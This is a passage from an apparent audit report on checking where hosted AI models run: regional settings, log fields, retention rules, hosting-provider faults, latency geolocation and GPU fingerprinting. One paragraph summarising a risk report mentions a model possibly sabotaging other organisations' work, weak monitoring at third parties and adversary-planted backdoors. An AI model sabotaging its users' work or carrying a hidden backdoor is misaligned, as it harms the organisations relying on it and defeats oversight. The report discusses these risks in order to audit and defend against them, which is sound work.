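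Mistral, a French AI developer, lets customers choose a region through the network address they use. Mistral's *Regional inference* describes an EU address, a US address and a global address, for which the company doesn't commit to a location. Programs that don't specify a region use the global address. The EU address leads to data centres in the EU and in European Free Trade Association countries, which include Norway and Switzerland, so it needs the same caution as Microsoft's EU zone. Mistral may handle account details, billing and usage statistics outside the chosen region. The regional addresses don't support agents, batch jobs or file storage, and Mistral's regional guarantee doesn't cover workloads that depend on unsupported features.

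When requests pass through an intermediary, its location matters too. Vercel runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to many model providers, and its *AI Gateway Regional Inference* distinguishes where the gateway receives a request from where the model runs. A customer who restricts only the model to the EU may still have prompts pass through a Vercel data centre on another continent. If the chosen region can't serve the model, the request fails instead of running elsewhere. However, web searches that the model makes through the gateway can run outside the region, and they can contain text derived from the prompt.

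| Setting | Widest area for processing | Who can widen it | Record for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry, EU data zone | Nine countries in May 2026, two of them outside the EU | Microsoft, without notice; staff who can create deployments | No location field in Microsoft's guides to the setting |
| Foundry, regional | The region or its geography | Staff who can create deployments | The same |
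| Bedrock, geographic profile | A fixed list for each profile and source region | Staff who can switch profiles | The region that ran the model |
| Bedrock, global profile | All commercial regions | AWS, by adding regions | The region that ran the model |
| Claude API, "us" | The United States | Any programmer, unless the allowed list prevents it | "us" |
| Claude API, "global" | Any available geography | Anthropic | "global" |
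| Mistral, EU address | EU and EFTA countries | Staff who can change the address | The customer's own log of the address |

### What each request leaves behind

AWS keeps the most useful of these records in CloudTrail, its log of activity in a customer's account. CloudTrail stores an entry for each Bedrock request in the source region and records that region in the field `awsRegion`. If the request uses an inference profile, the field `inferenceRegion` contains the region that processed it. When the source region is Frankfurt, `awsRegion` is always Frankfurt, even if the model ran elsewhere, so an auditor who searched only that field would miss requests processed in other regions.

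Claude's responses include a field called `inference_geo`, which Anthropic describes as "indicating where inference ran". The value "us" names a country, but the sample response in Anthropic's *Create a Message*, for a request that specifies no geo, has the value "global". The sample isn't a real reply (it combines a friendly greeting with a refusal on cybersecurity grounds), but Anthropic's usage reports can also group requests only by "us", "global" and "not_available" (for models released before February 2026), according to Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*. A customer that sends global requests therefore can't learn from these fields which country handled them.

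The usage reports are better for catching mistakes in a US-only workspace. One query shows whether any usage in the period was recorded as "global", so the auditor can check all the traffic instead of a sample. A daily report covers at most 31 days, so January to June takes six queries. Customers who use the Anthropic-run service on AWS can't run these queries and must check their account's usage page instead.

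Mistral advises customers to keep their own log of the address, model, time and request identifier. It calls the address the source of truth for the "requested processing geography", so the log shows which geography the customer requested but can't show where Mistral ran the model. Vercel reports a region in its response when the customer has chosen one, but Vercel forwards the request to a provider, so its report is less direct evidence of where the model ran than the provider's own record.

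Microsoft's guides to deployment types and data privacy describe no field that identifies the region that processed a particular request. An auditor can record the deployment's type and region, and should ask Microsoft whether it keeps anything more detailed. Microsoft normally stores some prompts and outputs for abuse monitoring, but approved customers can turn this storage off. An auditor can check whether it is off in the resource's settings, which contain an attribute named `ContentLogging` with the value "false" when it is off and omit the attribute when it is on.

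### Reading one log entry

Suppose the seller gives the hospital's auditor this CloudTrail entry for the model that checks summaries. The entry is invented, and shortened to the fields that matter:

```
eventTime:        2026-03-12T09:14:07Z
eventName:        InvokeModel
awsRegion:        eu-central-1
modelId:          eu.anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1
inferenceRegion:  eu-north-1
```

At 09:14 UTC on 12 March, the seller's account sent a request from Frankfurt (eu-central-1) through the European profile for Claude Opus 4.6, and Bedrock ran the model in Stockholm (eu-north-1). If the entry is accurate, the promise to process the hospital's data in Frankfurt did not hold for this request, though a promise to process it in the EU would have. The seller had chosen a profile with the prefix "eu.", which permits processing in other European regions, so the routing was not a malfunction.

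This is fairly strong evidence against the seller, because AWS has no obvious reason to falsely record that a request was processed in Stockholm. If the last field had been eu-central-1, the entry would have been weaker evidence that the seller kept its promise, because it would have covered one request among thousands and the auditor would have had only AWS's word for it.

The entry leaves out most of what the hospital asked about. It doesn't identify the zone, building, server or accelerator, and contains nothing about co-tenants. It also doesn't show whether AWS kept a copy of the prompt or which staff could access the machine. The model identifier records which model the seller requested, but doesn't confirm which weights produced the answer.

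The log comes from the seller's account, so the seller could leave out awkward entries. CloudTrail can produce signed hourly digests of its log files that let an auditor detect later changes or deletions, but only if the seller turned this on beforehand. CloudTrail's built-in history goes back only 90 days, so an audit of January to June also requires the seller to have been saving the log. The auditor can also compare counts. If the application checked 40,000 summaries in March and the log has 38,500 entries, at least 1,500 requests went through another account or provider, or never reached Bedrock.

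### Zones, racks and hosts on rented machines

An owner that rents a machine can get more detail from the platform. Each large provider runs a metadata service, which programs can reach only from inside the machine. On AWS it supplies the signed identity document, the zone's ID and, on a Dedicated Host, the host's identifier. Azure's version includes a fault domain, which is a number identifying a group of machines that share a power source and a network switch, roughly a rack. The number distinguishes groups only within one customer's deployment, so an auditor can't use it to find a particular rack.

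Providers also have interfaces that report where machines sit in the network, because large AI jobs run faster when machines exchanging data are close together. For supported instance types, AWS's DescribeInstanceTopology returns a chain of identifiers for the network layers above a machine. Machines that share the last identifier are close neighbours in the network. Google Cloud similarly identifies the cluster, a block, a smaller block inside it and the host for some GPU machines.

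An owner that records these identifiers every hour can notice changes, such as a restarted machine coming back under a different part of the network, and can see when eight servers meant to be together are spread over two blocks. The owner can't use them to locate the machine, because the providers publish no list that matches identifiers to buildings. The identifiers also don't reveal which other customers share a server. AWS scrambles them separately for each account, so two customers on the same server see different strings and can't discover each other by comparing them.

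### The price of a narrower area

Anthropic charges 1.1 times its standard token prices for US-only inference on Claude 4.6 and later models, and Mistral also charges 1.1 times its standard prices at its regional addresses. Vercel passes on the provider's regional price and adds its own fees: $0.10 per 1,000 requests to enforce a region for a whole team, and 5% of the inference cost to receive requests in a chosen region. A customer that would spend €20,000 a month on tokens at standard prices pays €2,000 more at 1.1 times those prices.

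Losing discounts and features can cost a customer more than the surcharge. Foundry halves the price of batch jobs that can wait about 24 hours, but only for global and data zone deployments. The seller would therefore pay about twice as much to summarise a hospital's old records in one region, assuming the same token price. Global deployments also get new models first and have the highest initial limits on traffic.

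Changing one setting from "us" to "global" lowers a Claude bill by about 9%, so after signing the contract, a seller under pressure to cut costs has a reason to widen the area where the model may run. The auditor should ask for the history of the setting over the contract period, because a check on the day of the audit would not show that the seller had switched back the week before.

An invoice at the higher rate is some evidence that the seller bought the restricted service. An estimate from Anthropic's developer software adds no further evidence because it is based on the response field. Anthropic explains that the software multiplies its estimate by 1.1 when that field is "us".

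### Who writes the location field

All the providers' location fields and invoices are self-reported, and how much they can reveal depends on which part of the platform writes them. If the routing software fills in the location before it sends a request on, the log will contain the intended location even when the request goes elsewhere. The misrouting that affected Claude in August 2025 was a similar error, though it involved the wrong type of server, not the wrong country. If the server that runs the model fills in the location instead, the log can reveal such an error. The providers don't explain in their guides which design they use, so the auditor should ask them.

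Neither design helps against an operator that deliberately writes false entries, because a false region name looks the same as a true one. On a rented machine, the owner can at least compare the location the platform reports with how long signals take to reach computers in known places.

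## What a model's owner sees when another company serves the model

A model's owner can run its own timing tests on a machine it rents, but when another company sells the model, the owner has no machine to test, and the logs belong to the platform and its customers. What the owner can still see depends on which company runs the model, which varies among platforms that sell the same model.

### Amazon Bedrock's deployment accounts

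After an owner delivers its model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the software, a full duplicate that doesn't depend on the original. AWS puts the copy in the deployment account it keeps for that owner in each region and uses it to process customers' prompts there. The owner can't access the account, the logs or the conversations.

If the seller of the record-summarising service uses a Claude model on Bedrock to check its summaries, the hospital has to trust AWS, but not Anthropic, with patients' records. Anthropic never receives the prompts, so a break-in at Anthropic or a court order addressed to it can't expose them.

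The owner loses oversight in return. It can't check which version of its software AWS runs in Frankfurt, on which chips or with what settings, and it can't read a conversation in which the model failed. If the owner corrects its software, customers presumably get the correction only after AWS has installed it in each region's account. The owner can therefore tell an auditor what it had delivered by 12 March, but the auditor has to ask AWS what was running in Frankfurt that day. The evidence that the owner has no access also comes from AWS, in its documentation and in any audit report that covers tests of those access controls.

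### How the retention rules changed in 2026

For a few days in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only in a mode called `provider_data_share`, which shared their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days and allowed its staff to review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted the data to catch new kinds of attack that its automatic filters might miss. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's whole value was in being a neutral place between companies and model developers. On 12 June, three days after the launch, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models, citing a US export-control directive.

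AWS has since changed the rule. It still accepts the old mode but now labels it "legacy" and no longer shares anything with developers under it. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 should choose a newer mode, `aws_review`, in which AWS keeps all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff may read some of them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but the retention guide allows review of any request. Until AWS reconciles the two documents, an auditor should assume that any request may be reviewed.

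AWS stores these copies in the region that processed the request. If Bedrock routes a Fable request from Frankfurt to Stockholm, the patient's record may stay in Stockholm for a month. The change doesn't affect Claude models released before Fable 5, so the seller can avoid it by staying with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic still has some control. It made human review a condition of access to the Fable models, and it manages customers' eligibility for zero retention. Customers that qualify for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are exempt from retention until 31 December 2026, so an auditor can't assume the exemption still holds after that date. But Anthropic can't read what AWS's reviewers read, so it can't check how well they do the review it required.

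An auditor can check the retention setting in the seller's account, but needs to check it in each region and project. The setting applies to one region at a time, and a project's setting overrides the account's, so a project can permit retention even if its account forbids it. InfoQ reports that activity on `bedrock-mantle`, one of Bedrock's two sets of network addresses, appears in CloudTrail under a separate source name, so a search for ordinary Bedrock events would miss a change to the retention setting made there.

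### The same model on other platforms

*Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026), a customer's April question on Microsoft's support forum, quotes a passage from Anthropic's documentation that limits the promise "no conversation data sent to Anthropic" to Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. InfoQ reported in June, however, that Anthropic's data-sharing requirement for Fable 5 applied on every platform that offered the model. A customer that uses the newest Claude models through Google therefore has reason to ask for the current terms.

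Some safety checks pass to the company that runs the model. Anthropic says its own detection of child sexual abuse material covers its "first-party services". On Bedrock, AWS screens images for such material and may report it to the authorities. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a similar filter, which checks the images customers send to Claude but not the model's answers.

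Anthropic itself runs Claude on Microsoft Foundry. Its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options. Under "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic operates its service on Microsoft's infrastructure and keeps any retained content there, including conversations that its safety systems flag for staff review. Classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. Under "Hosted on Anthropic", the model runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, and only global processing is available. The Fable and Mythos models come only with the second option, so a customer can buy Claude Fable 5.2 from Microsoft's catalogue and pay for it through Azure without the model ever running on a Microsoft machine.

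Microsoft says Claude on Azure runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra systems. Bedrock's customers can't learn that much about their chips, but Microsoft's statement describes the service in general and doesn't show which hardware ran a particular request.

Microsoft operates other models in the same catalogue. It hosts those it offers as serverless deployments and is the data processor for their prompts. It also runs OpenAI's models on Azure, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Knowing that a customer uses Foundry is therefore not enough to tell who operates the model.

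Anthropic also runs Claude Platform on AWS, which became generally available in May 2026. AWS (2026) announced that the service processes customers' data "outside the AWS security boundary". This boundary marks what AWS controls, so data can be outside it and still be on AWS's own infrastructure, where Anthropic runs the service for newer workspaces. The service's pool of capacity is separate from those of Bedrock and Anthropic's direct API, so a test of one is weak evidence about the others.

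An auditor can tell which of the two AWS services the seller uses from the network addresses in the seller's code. Addresses for the Anthropic-run service begin with `aws-external-anthropic`, and Bedrock's begin with `bedrock-runtime` or `bedrock-mantle`.

| Where the customer buys Claude | Who runs the model | Whose infrastructure | Anthropic's access to prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | AWS | AWS's | None |
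| Google's Vertex AI | Google | Google's | None, according to guidance quoted in April 2026 |
| Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Processes them and can review flagged content |
| Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Processes them |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS's, or possibly others' for workspaces created before 18 September 2026 | Processes them |

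### The three Claude faults of 2025

Anthropic's postmortem of its 2025 faults is unusual because it gives figures for the same error on Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for longer inputs. At its peak, it affected 16% of requests on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Bedrock. On Vertex AI the share was below 0.0004%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some of them were affected much more than the averages suggest because routing was "sticky", meaning that later requests tended to go to the same server.

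On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own service. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

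Since December 2024, engineers had used a workaround to stop the software on TPUs from dropping the most probable next token. In late August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in arithmetic precision, and removed the workaround. This exposed a compiler error that the workaround had been masking. Before choosing a token, the software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates. For some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), the error made that method return completely wrong candidates.

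The compiler error was hard to catch because it depended on which operations had run just before and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could fail on one run and work on the next. Anthropic confirmed the error in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but never reproduced it in Sonnet 4. The company switched to an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

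Anthropic's tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If one bad token appears early in a long calculation and the model corrects itself, a benchmark that marks only the final answer records a success. The test results were also noisy. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers didn't connect them with a routine load-balancing change made that day.

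Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis because they restrict access most for conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, which were often the ones that would have shown the fault. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live systems and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. If limited access to conversations made the faults hard to find on Anthropic's own service, an owner with no access will probably depend heavily on the platform to find them.

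### The unexplained Bedrock figure

AWS says in its documentation that model owners can't see Bedrock's logs, yet Anthropic published the share of Bedrock requests that went to the wrong servers. Both can be true. AWS could have counted the misrouted requests in its own logs and given Anthropic the figure without revealing any prompts. Anthropic's software might also report technical statistics back to Anthropic, or Anthropic might have estimated the share from the routing rules. Neither company says in its account which of these happened.

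The figures probably came from counting routing records, and almost certainly not from sending test requests. The fault rate on Vertex AI was below one in 250,000, and at that rate a tester would need to send about 750,000 requests to have a 95% chance of hitting the fault even once. If the figures did come from routing records, a platform can measure such faults precisely without showing the owner any customer's data.

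The postmortem also doesn't explain why the peak error rate on Bedrock was about 90 times lower than in the worst hour on Anthropic's own service, or which company installs corrections on Bedrock. Anthropic had finished correcting the routing on its own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September. The error on Bedrock had begun by 12 August, and the correction was still being rolled out there when Anthropic published the postmortem.

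Bedrock's customers were also unaffected by the other two faults, as were Vertex AI's. For Bedrock, the reason is probably the hardware rather than the separation between owner and platform, since both faults occurred on TPUs, Google's chips, which Bedrock probably doesn't use. For Vertex AI, the more likely explanation, at least for the corrupted output, is that Anthropic had deployed the bad configuration only to the servers for its own service.

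An owner negotiating with a platform could ask for regular counts of routing errors, failed requests and software versions in each region. A platform that already collects these counts would have little reason to refuse. An auditor could also use the counts to check the owner's statements about quality.

### What Anthropic's risk reports say about oversight

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, says the company doesn't have "nearly as much ability to monitor deployments at third parties" as it has internally. The passage is about the danger that a model might sabotage the work of another AI developer or a government, so the third parties are mainly the organisations using Claude. Anthropic expects these organisations to have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy sabotage themselves. It counts this as a moderate safeguard at other AI developers but a weak one in governments.

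Anthropic has the least visibility into Claude Gov, a version for national-security work that runs on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. All its users hold security clearances, and Anthropic doesn't monitor how they use it. The report acknowledges that this limited visibility makes it harder to test the model in realistic conditions before deployment, and therefore harder to be confident of catching a backdoor an adversary had planted.

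A second risk report followed in August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, Anthropic defends 30-day retention partly on the grounds that it caught several real attacks only by comparing many requests over time. This is a serious argument for letting someone access stored prompts, but it doesn't settle who. On Bedrock, AWS now compares the requests and doesn't share their content with Anthropic. An attacker who split a campaign between Bedrock and Anthropic's own service might look harmless to both companies unless they exchange warnings.

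The August report also mentions a bug that weakened a safeguard on one deployment platform for a few days after Fable 5's launch. The safeguard protects against copying by shortening and rewording the notes Claude writes between actions, so that competitors can't easily train on them. An owner that sells through several platforms has to confirm that each safeguard works on all of them. Anthropic also expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security.

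### Open-weight models and Moonshot's tests

If an owner publishes a model's weights, anyone can host the model without telling the owner. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them. After it released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported benchmark scores that didn't match the official ones. Wrong settings caused many of these mismatches. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Moonshot also found subtler differences when it tested other companies' services. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls these differences "widespread" but gives no scores for individual hosts.

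Other testers had found differences too. In July 2025, Liang (2025) tried an earlier version, Kimi K2, on seven platforms and found significant differences in speed, quality and consistency, though the test used only one writing task and one programming task, too few to rank the hosts. Moonshot's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* cites a test by Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, in which the official service did much better at tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to have a program do something, such as run a search.

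Moonshot checks vendors with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six tests, each aimed at a different kind of mistake. The first five are open source.

| Test | What the host's service has to do | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Enforce the required settings | The host lets users run the model with settings that harm its answers |
| OCRBench | Read text in images, in a five-minute check | A broken image pipeline |
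| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Faulty preparation of images |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics with long answers | Memory errors or excessive compression that short tests miss |
| Tool calls | Call tools when the official service does, in the correct format | Errors that accumulate when the model works as an agent |
| SWE-Bench | Complete whole programming tasks | Problems that appear only in long agent work |

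A host must pass the parameter check before the other checks begin. The program described in EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* sends short requests with a forbidden value for one setting at a time and checks that the host rejects them. It then confirms that the host accepts the default values. A host that accepts a forbidden temperature fails, even if its copy of the weights is perfect.

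The tool-call test uses the official service's decisions as the reference and summarises the agreement in an F1 score. If the official service calls a tool on $A$ prompts, the host on $B$, and both on $C$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{A+B}.$$

Suppose the official service calls a tool on 500 prompts and the host on 480, and 450 of those prompts are the same. The score is 2 × 450 / (500 + 480), or about 0.92. The test separately checks whether the calls have the correct format, because a well-timed call is useless if the receiving program can't read it.

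For the mathematics test, Moonshot's reference score is 98.4%, averaged over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems. With 960 answers, chance alone would typically move the score by no more than about 0.4 percentage points between runs, so a host's score of 95% would need another explanation. Moonshot's own run of the full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so an owner could repeat it occasionally but probably not every hour.

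By the same arithmetic, the verifier is good at finding a host that always runs a damaged copy of the model but poor at finding one that occasionally does. Suppose a routing error lowers the score on affected requests by 20 points. If it affects 16% of requests, the overall score falls by 3.2 points, which is easy to detect. At Bedrock's 0.18%, the overall score falls by less than 0.04 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise.

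Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, so it gains if they look bad. Publishing most of the test code reduces this problem, because hosts and customers can repeat the measurements. But Moonshot's official service is still the standard, so a mistake there could make a correct host look wrong. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard, which would give hosts a reason to improve, but also to recognise well-known benchmark questions and treat them specially.

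The owner of a closed model can run similar tests on Bedrock or Vertex AI by buying access as an ordinary customer. Statistical comparisons of outputs can detect smaller changes than benchmark scores can. But a model could get a perfect score on a server in any country and on several kinds of chip. To investigate the server's location and chip directly, the auditor needs a machine that will run the auditor's own code.

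## Measuring where a rented machine is and which accelerator it has

An auditor with access to a rented machine can time messages between it and landmarks, which are computers at known places, to work out the farthest it could be from each one. The auditor can also run a program on the accelerator that measures how long the chip's memory takes to respond, which helps to identify the type of chip and perhaps the individual chip. Suppose the seller of the record-summarising service has moved its model to a rented GPU server, and the cloud provider reports that the server is in Frankfurt.

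### From delay to distance

A landmark sends the machine a short message, the machine replies, and the landmark records the round-trip time $\rho$. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so the machine can be no further from the landmark than

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\kappa c,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, and $\kappa$ is the fraction of that speed at which the signal travels. In glass fibre $\kappa$ is about 2/3, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 km to the radius. A reply after 0.79 milliseconds puts the machine within ½ × 0.00079 × 2/3 × 300,000 = 79 km.

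The machine is usually much closer than $r$. Cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the machine takes time to reply. These delays can only lengthen $\rho$, so the auditor should send many messages and keep the fastest reply.

Frankfurt is about 130 km from the nearest foreign border, with France. If a landmark in the city gets a reply in less than 1.3 milliseconds, the machine is in Germany, provided the signal went through ordinary fibre. A provider with a microwave link could send signals at almost the speed of light. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 allows for this. The reply after 0.79 milliseconds then gives a radius of 118 km, and the limit for Germany falls to about 0.87 milliseconds. An auditor who suspects deception should use the stricter limit, which an honest provider's machine can still meet if it is near the landmark.

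Each landmark gives a disk on the map that must contain the machine, so with several landmarks the machine must be where the disks overlap. If the fastest reply to a landmark in Frankfurt takes 4 milliseconds, the disk has a radius of 400 km, and the machine could be in Amsterdam, Brussels or Zurich. If a landmark in Berlin gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the machine is also within 500 km of Berlin. That rules out all three cities (Amsterdam, for example, is 577 km from Berlin) but not Frankfurt. Plzeň in the Czech Republic is still inside both disks, so the auditor needs another landmark or a faster reply to show that the machine is in Germany.

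Many geolocation systems use typical network delays to estimate how far away a machine is, instead of calculating the maximum possible distance. This narrows down the machine's location more when everyone is honest, but a dishonest provider can exploit it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that a satellite connection or a private cable can avoid the usual detours and queues, so the machine replies faster than expected and seems closer than it is. A straighter cable doesn't invalidate the maximum distance, because that calculation already assumes a perfectly straight cable.

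### Why a long delay proves nothing

A short delay shows that whatever replied is near the landmark, because no signal can travel faster than light. A long delay could mean that the machine is far away, that the network is congested, or that the provider made a nearby machine wait before replying.

Suppose the provider claims the server is in Frankfurt, but it is actually in Virginia, about 6,500 km away. If the provider has made an honest mistake, a landmark in Virginia will get a reply within a millisecond or two, which puts the server within 200 km and refutes the claim. If the provider is lying, it can delay every reply by 90 milliseconds. The disk of possible locations around the Virginia landmark then has a radius of more than 9,000 km and includes Frankfurt, so no measurement contradicts the claim.

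The provider still can't produce a fast reply in Frankfurt, because the signal alone takes about 65 milliseconds to travel through fibre to Virginia and back. The auditor should therefore require a reply to a Frankfurt landmark within 0.87 milliseconds, and treat the location as unproven if it doesn't arrive. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a similar rule for regulators, who could assume the worst about any chip whose measurements don't rule out a forbidden country. A hospital should be more careful, because a firewall that ignores the messages or a roundabout route could make a machine that really is in Frankfurt fail the test. A failure is a reason to question the provider, but not proof of a breach.

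The auditor also has to trust the landmarks. An attacker could disable them by flooding them with traffic, or could tamper with their clocks. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many well-protected landmarks and repeating the measurements.

### What replies at a managed endpoint

Measuring the network delay to a managed endpoint may locate only its front-end servers, which receive requests and forward them to the machines running the model. A front-end server in Frankfurt can accept a connection in under a millisecond and then send the prompt to Stockholm. The server is in effect a relay, even though nobody intends to deceive the auditor.

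The auditor could time the model's answer instead, since that has to come from wherever the model runs. But a language model often takes more than 200 milliseconds to answer, and a round trip of 200 milliseconds gives a radius of 20,000 km, which is half the Earth's circumference and so rules out no location on Earth. Sending a request from Frankfurt to Stockholm, about 1,200 km away, adds at least 12 milliseconds, but so could a slightly longer prompt or a busier server. A sudden and lasting increase of that size might justify asking the platform about it.

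Something in front of a rented machine, such as a firewall, can also reply on its behalf. The auditor can reduce this risk by installing a small program on the machine. The program answers each message with a number calculated from the message and a secret, so a firewall that doesn't know the secret can't give the right answer. A determined provider could still get around this, because it controls the machine and might copy the secret to another one.

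### Locating three rented GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested these methods on rented GPUs in June 2026, using only an ordinary tenant's access. The results varied greatly with the landmarks used.

The first test used a machine claimed to be in Sofia, Bulgaria. The machine measured its delay to 48 landmarks, of which 30 answered. The smallest disk had a radius of 3,168 km, which corresponds to a round trip of about 32 milliseconds. Alpay and Alpay report that the disks ruled out 9 of 11 false locations, but their list contains only ten, plus Sofia. New York and Mumbai were among the nine ruled out. The tenth, Reykjavik, is about 3,700 km from Sofia and lay inside every disk.

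A hospital whose contract specifies Germany can't rely on measurements that don't distinguish Bulgaria from Iceland. Alpay and Alpay resolved the ambiguity with two other clues. The machine's traffic entered the network of Cloudflare, an internet company, in Sofia, and its address belonged to a Bulgarian telecoms operator. Both clues help catch mistakes, but the second is weaker evidence of the server's location because it shows who runs the network.

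For a B200, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, they reversed the direction and had landmarks contact the machine. This reaches more landmarks and relies on clocks the provider doesn't control. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices at published locations. The machine ignored ordinary pings, so the devices timed a connection to an open network port. Replies reached 169 devices, the nearest in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79 km disk calculated above. Together the measurements placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations.

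The same method placed a V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, within 270 km of its claimed location and also rejected all 11 alternatives. Almost as many landmarks replied for the V100 (167) as for the B200, but the smallest disk had a radius of 298 km because no usable landmark was as close as the B200's nearest one. A single nearby landmark narrows the location more than a hundred distant ones. If the landmark had been in Frankfurt, a radius of 79 km would have shown that the machine was in Germany, while a radius of 298 km would also have included Strasbourg, Luxembourg and Liège.

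Alpay and Alpay discarded one of the B200's 169 readings as physically impossible because a device registered far away reported a reply in under a millisecond. They attribute this to an error in the registered location, which is the most likely explanation when the other 168 devices agree. But an auditor would see the same reading if a second machine near that device were answering for the same address, so it is worth asking the device's operator where it is before discarding the reading. A wrong location for the nearest landmark would be more serious, because the smallest disk depends on it and the larger disks might not reveal the error. For an important audit, the auditor should place a landmark in the city itself or find several nearby that agree.

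RIPE Atlas publishes the readings under a measurement number, so the hospital could recalculate the disks without trusting the seller's auditor.

### A timing map of the chip

A tenant can query the driver software for the accelerator's model name, but the provider could falsify the result. The time the chip takes to read its own memory is harder to change.

An NVIDIA GPU contains many separate processors, called streaming multiprocessors, connected to memory by a network on the chip. A processor can reach some parts of memory faster than others, depending on where both sit on that network. Alpay and Alpay measured these differences as follows:

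1. Their program starts one task on each processor and records the processor's number.
2. The tasks take turns, so only one reads memory at a time.
3. Each task reads a chain of memory locations in which every read has to finish before the next can begin. The reads skip the processor's private cache, a small store of recent data, so each one has to cross the chip's network.
4. The program counts the clock cycles per read and enters the result in a table, with a row for each processor and a column for each part of memory.

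The resulting map stayed stable over six hours on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, while other work kept the chip fully busy. All 358 maps recorded in that time had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the first one. A typical read took about 350 cycles, and the median variation for a processor was 0.09 cycles.

A variation of the test reveals the type of chip. The program reads 64 locations spread across most of the GPU's main memory and also bypasses the shared cache. A standard method then divides the processors into the two groups whose timings differ most. If the chip's memory system has two halves, each group is fast at reading the locations that the other reads slowly, so the correlation between their timings is strongly negative.

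| Chip | Processors | Memory system | Groups found | Correlation between groups | Extra time to reach the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | One shared system | No real division | 0.00 | None |
| H200 | 132 | Shared cache in two halves | 66 and 66 | −0.95 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | Two pieces of silicon joined in one package | 74 and 74 | −0.76 | 30 cycles |

On the B200, a read took 278 cycles within one of its two pieces of silicon and 308 across both. This difference is more than 300 times the variation measured on the RTX 5090, so it is unlikely to be noise, even though the two figures come from different chips. A complete measurement took about 2.5 seconds, so a tenant could repeat it every day at almost no cost.

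If the provider bills the seller for a B200 and supplies a V100, this test should expose the switch. It might not distinguish closely related products. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 use the same processor design and differ mainly in their memory, so the division into groups would probably look the same for both. An auditor could separate them by filling the memory, because an H200 has 141 GB and most H100s have 80 GB. Alpay and Alpay tested only NVIDIA chips, and only one of each type. The method would need new programs and reference measurements for Google's TPUs or AWS's Trainium.

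Alpay and Alpay also tested whether the map could identify an individual chip, by comparing the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. After removing differences in average speed, they matched each processor's timings to the most similar ones from either chip. The match came from the correct chip every time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chips are different products with 170 and 188 processors, and an auditor could have told them apart by counting. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show whether the map distinguishes two chips of the same model, and cite earlier research for that claim.

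### Telling one H200 from another

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (May 2026), Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through Vast.ai, a marketplace for GPU time, and tried to recognise each one from small manufacturing differences.

In their method, one task on each of the chip's processors races to add 1 to a shared counter, and the number it gets back shows when it arrived. The program repeats the race over many rounds, and all the results together form the chip's hardware fingerprint. A starting number, called a seed, determines which task competes on each processor and how long it waits before starting. The same chip therefore gives a different fingerprint for each seed, which Tee and Happel confirmed on eight GPUs with 16 seeds.

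The main test used 480 runs of the program, ten on each GPU with each of two seeds. Eight of every ten runs supplied the registered fingerprints, and the other two tested recognition. The distance between two fingerprints was the sum of the differences between their corresponding numbers, and each test run was matched to the GPU with the closest registered fingerprint. A single run identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

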